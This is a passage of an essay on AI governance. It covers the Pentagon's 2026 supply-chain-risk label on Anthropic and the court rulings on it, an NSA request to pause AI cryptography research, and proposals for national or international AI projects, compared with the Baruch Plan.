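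On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused, and Hegseth applied the label under two laws. Two courts then reached different results.

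| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | An older law on military purchasing | A broader procurement security law of 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No | Yes, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | The court cancelled the label | The label stands |

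Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the appeals court had "no quarrel" with the California court's reading of the older law. But the two courts disagreed about the government's motive. Judge Rita Lin in California relied partly on officials' continued negotiations with Anthropic after they declared it a risk, which people would not normally do with a suspected saboteur. In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

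Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the 2018 law covered deliberate subversion, not a supplier's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed similar rulings three times since 2018.

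Anthropic says the label has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Here, a public body with no shareholders wanted fewer limits on AI than a company did, and it could punish the company far more severely than an ordinary customer could. But the dispute was about how the military may use a model, which is little evidence of how carefully a government would develop one. It also involved only one administration, and another might have accepted Anthropic's terms.

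### The cryptography request

The same administration reportedly asked for a slowdown later in the year. While testing unreleased models, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, asked both companies to pause this research, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). The agency wanted a small team to work closely with it on any further research.

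*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports that the administration asked for a pause, but that it is unclear whether every company complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China would steal the work. On December 8 the NSA disputed the reports and said it was not slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

In a joint statement on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic (2026) defended testing models for such abilities. They argued that early discovery gives defenders time to act and that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. They announced no pause, but they had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. Both companies are also hurrying to move their own systems by mid-2027 to newer encryption that the discoveries do not affect.

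If the reports are right, the government asked for restraint and the companies argued that rivals would go ahead anyway, a reversal of the usual roles. The companies' argument could be correct and still serve their interests, since a pause would have restricted their research. The government's motives were probably mixed too, because keeping the research away from China protects the public but also preserves an advantage for an agency that breaks codes. Moving the work to a team supervised by the agency would have changed who controlled the research without ending it.

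VandeHei reports that the administration has also rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compares this to a secret regulatory regime. If the report is accurate, a government can slow frontier AI without building any itself. But outsiders cannot judge whether the administration's reasons are good, because it does not publish them.

### Proposals for public AI projects

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. It proposed giving leading AI and data centre companies government money and long contracts. The companies would need less private capital but would still have shareholders, and the programme's declared purpose was to win a race with China. The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched a year later, is more modest. It opens government supercomputers and scientific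 data to AI research in partnership with companies, but it does not replace the frontier developers.

A government could go further and merge the American developers into one project. That would end the race among them, and their combined lead over foreign rivals might give them time for safety work. But China could see the merger as a bid for military dominance. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that a Manhattan Project for AI would provoke rivals to respond, possibly with sabotage. Having fewer competitors may add little safety if they are more hostile. In the model of racing teams, replacing five teams with two lowers the chance of disaster only from 45% to 42% if enmity doubles and everyone's capability is known. A single project would also leave nobody outside it able to check its work or offer its staff another job.

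Several European researchers and politicians favour a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded in 1954. CERN does no military work and publishes its results. An AI laboratory on this model would have no shareholders, but its scientists would still compete for credit, as two teams at CERN did when they raced to find the W and Z particles in the 1980s. It would also have to justify its budget to governments that wanted a return for their own industries. If companies continued to develop frontier AI independently, the laboratory would have to keep up with them or let them build the most advanced systems.

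Another model is Intelsat, the consortium that countries set up under American leadership in 1964 to run communications satellites. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, 2025) suggests that a similar group of countries could develop AGI together. Intelsat's members voted in proportion to their investment and earned a return on it, so the design gives countries a reason to join but keeps a profit motive.

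The most restrictive proposal is *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis. They want one international facility to develop advanced AI and every country to ban such work elsewhere.

| Proposal | Pressures it would remove or weaken | Pressures it would keep |
|---|---|---|
| National programme run through companies | The need for private capital | Profit, race pressure between companies and with China |
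| One merged national project | Race pressure between American developers | Rivalry with China, political deadlines, secrecy |
| "CERN for AI" beside existing companies | Shareholders' demands on the laboratory | Competition for credit and budgets, the companies' own race |
| Consortium modelled on Intelsat | Race pressure between members | Investors' wish for a return, rivalry with countries outside |
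| Exclusive international facility | Race pressure between developers, if every country complied | Staff ambition, disputes between governments, fear of secret projects |

Only the exclusive facility would eliminate race pressure between developers, and it depends on countries trusting one another or being able to detect cheating. The United States proposed something similar for nuclear energy in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have owned or controlled every dangerous stage of the work, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and refused to give up its veto over punishments. It was already building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.
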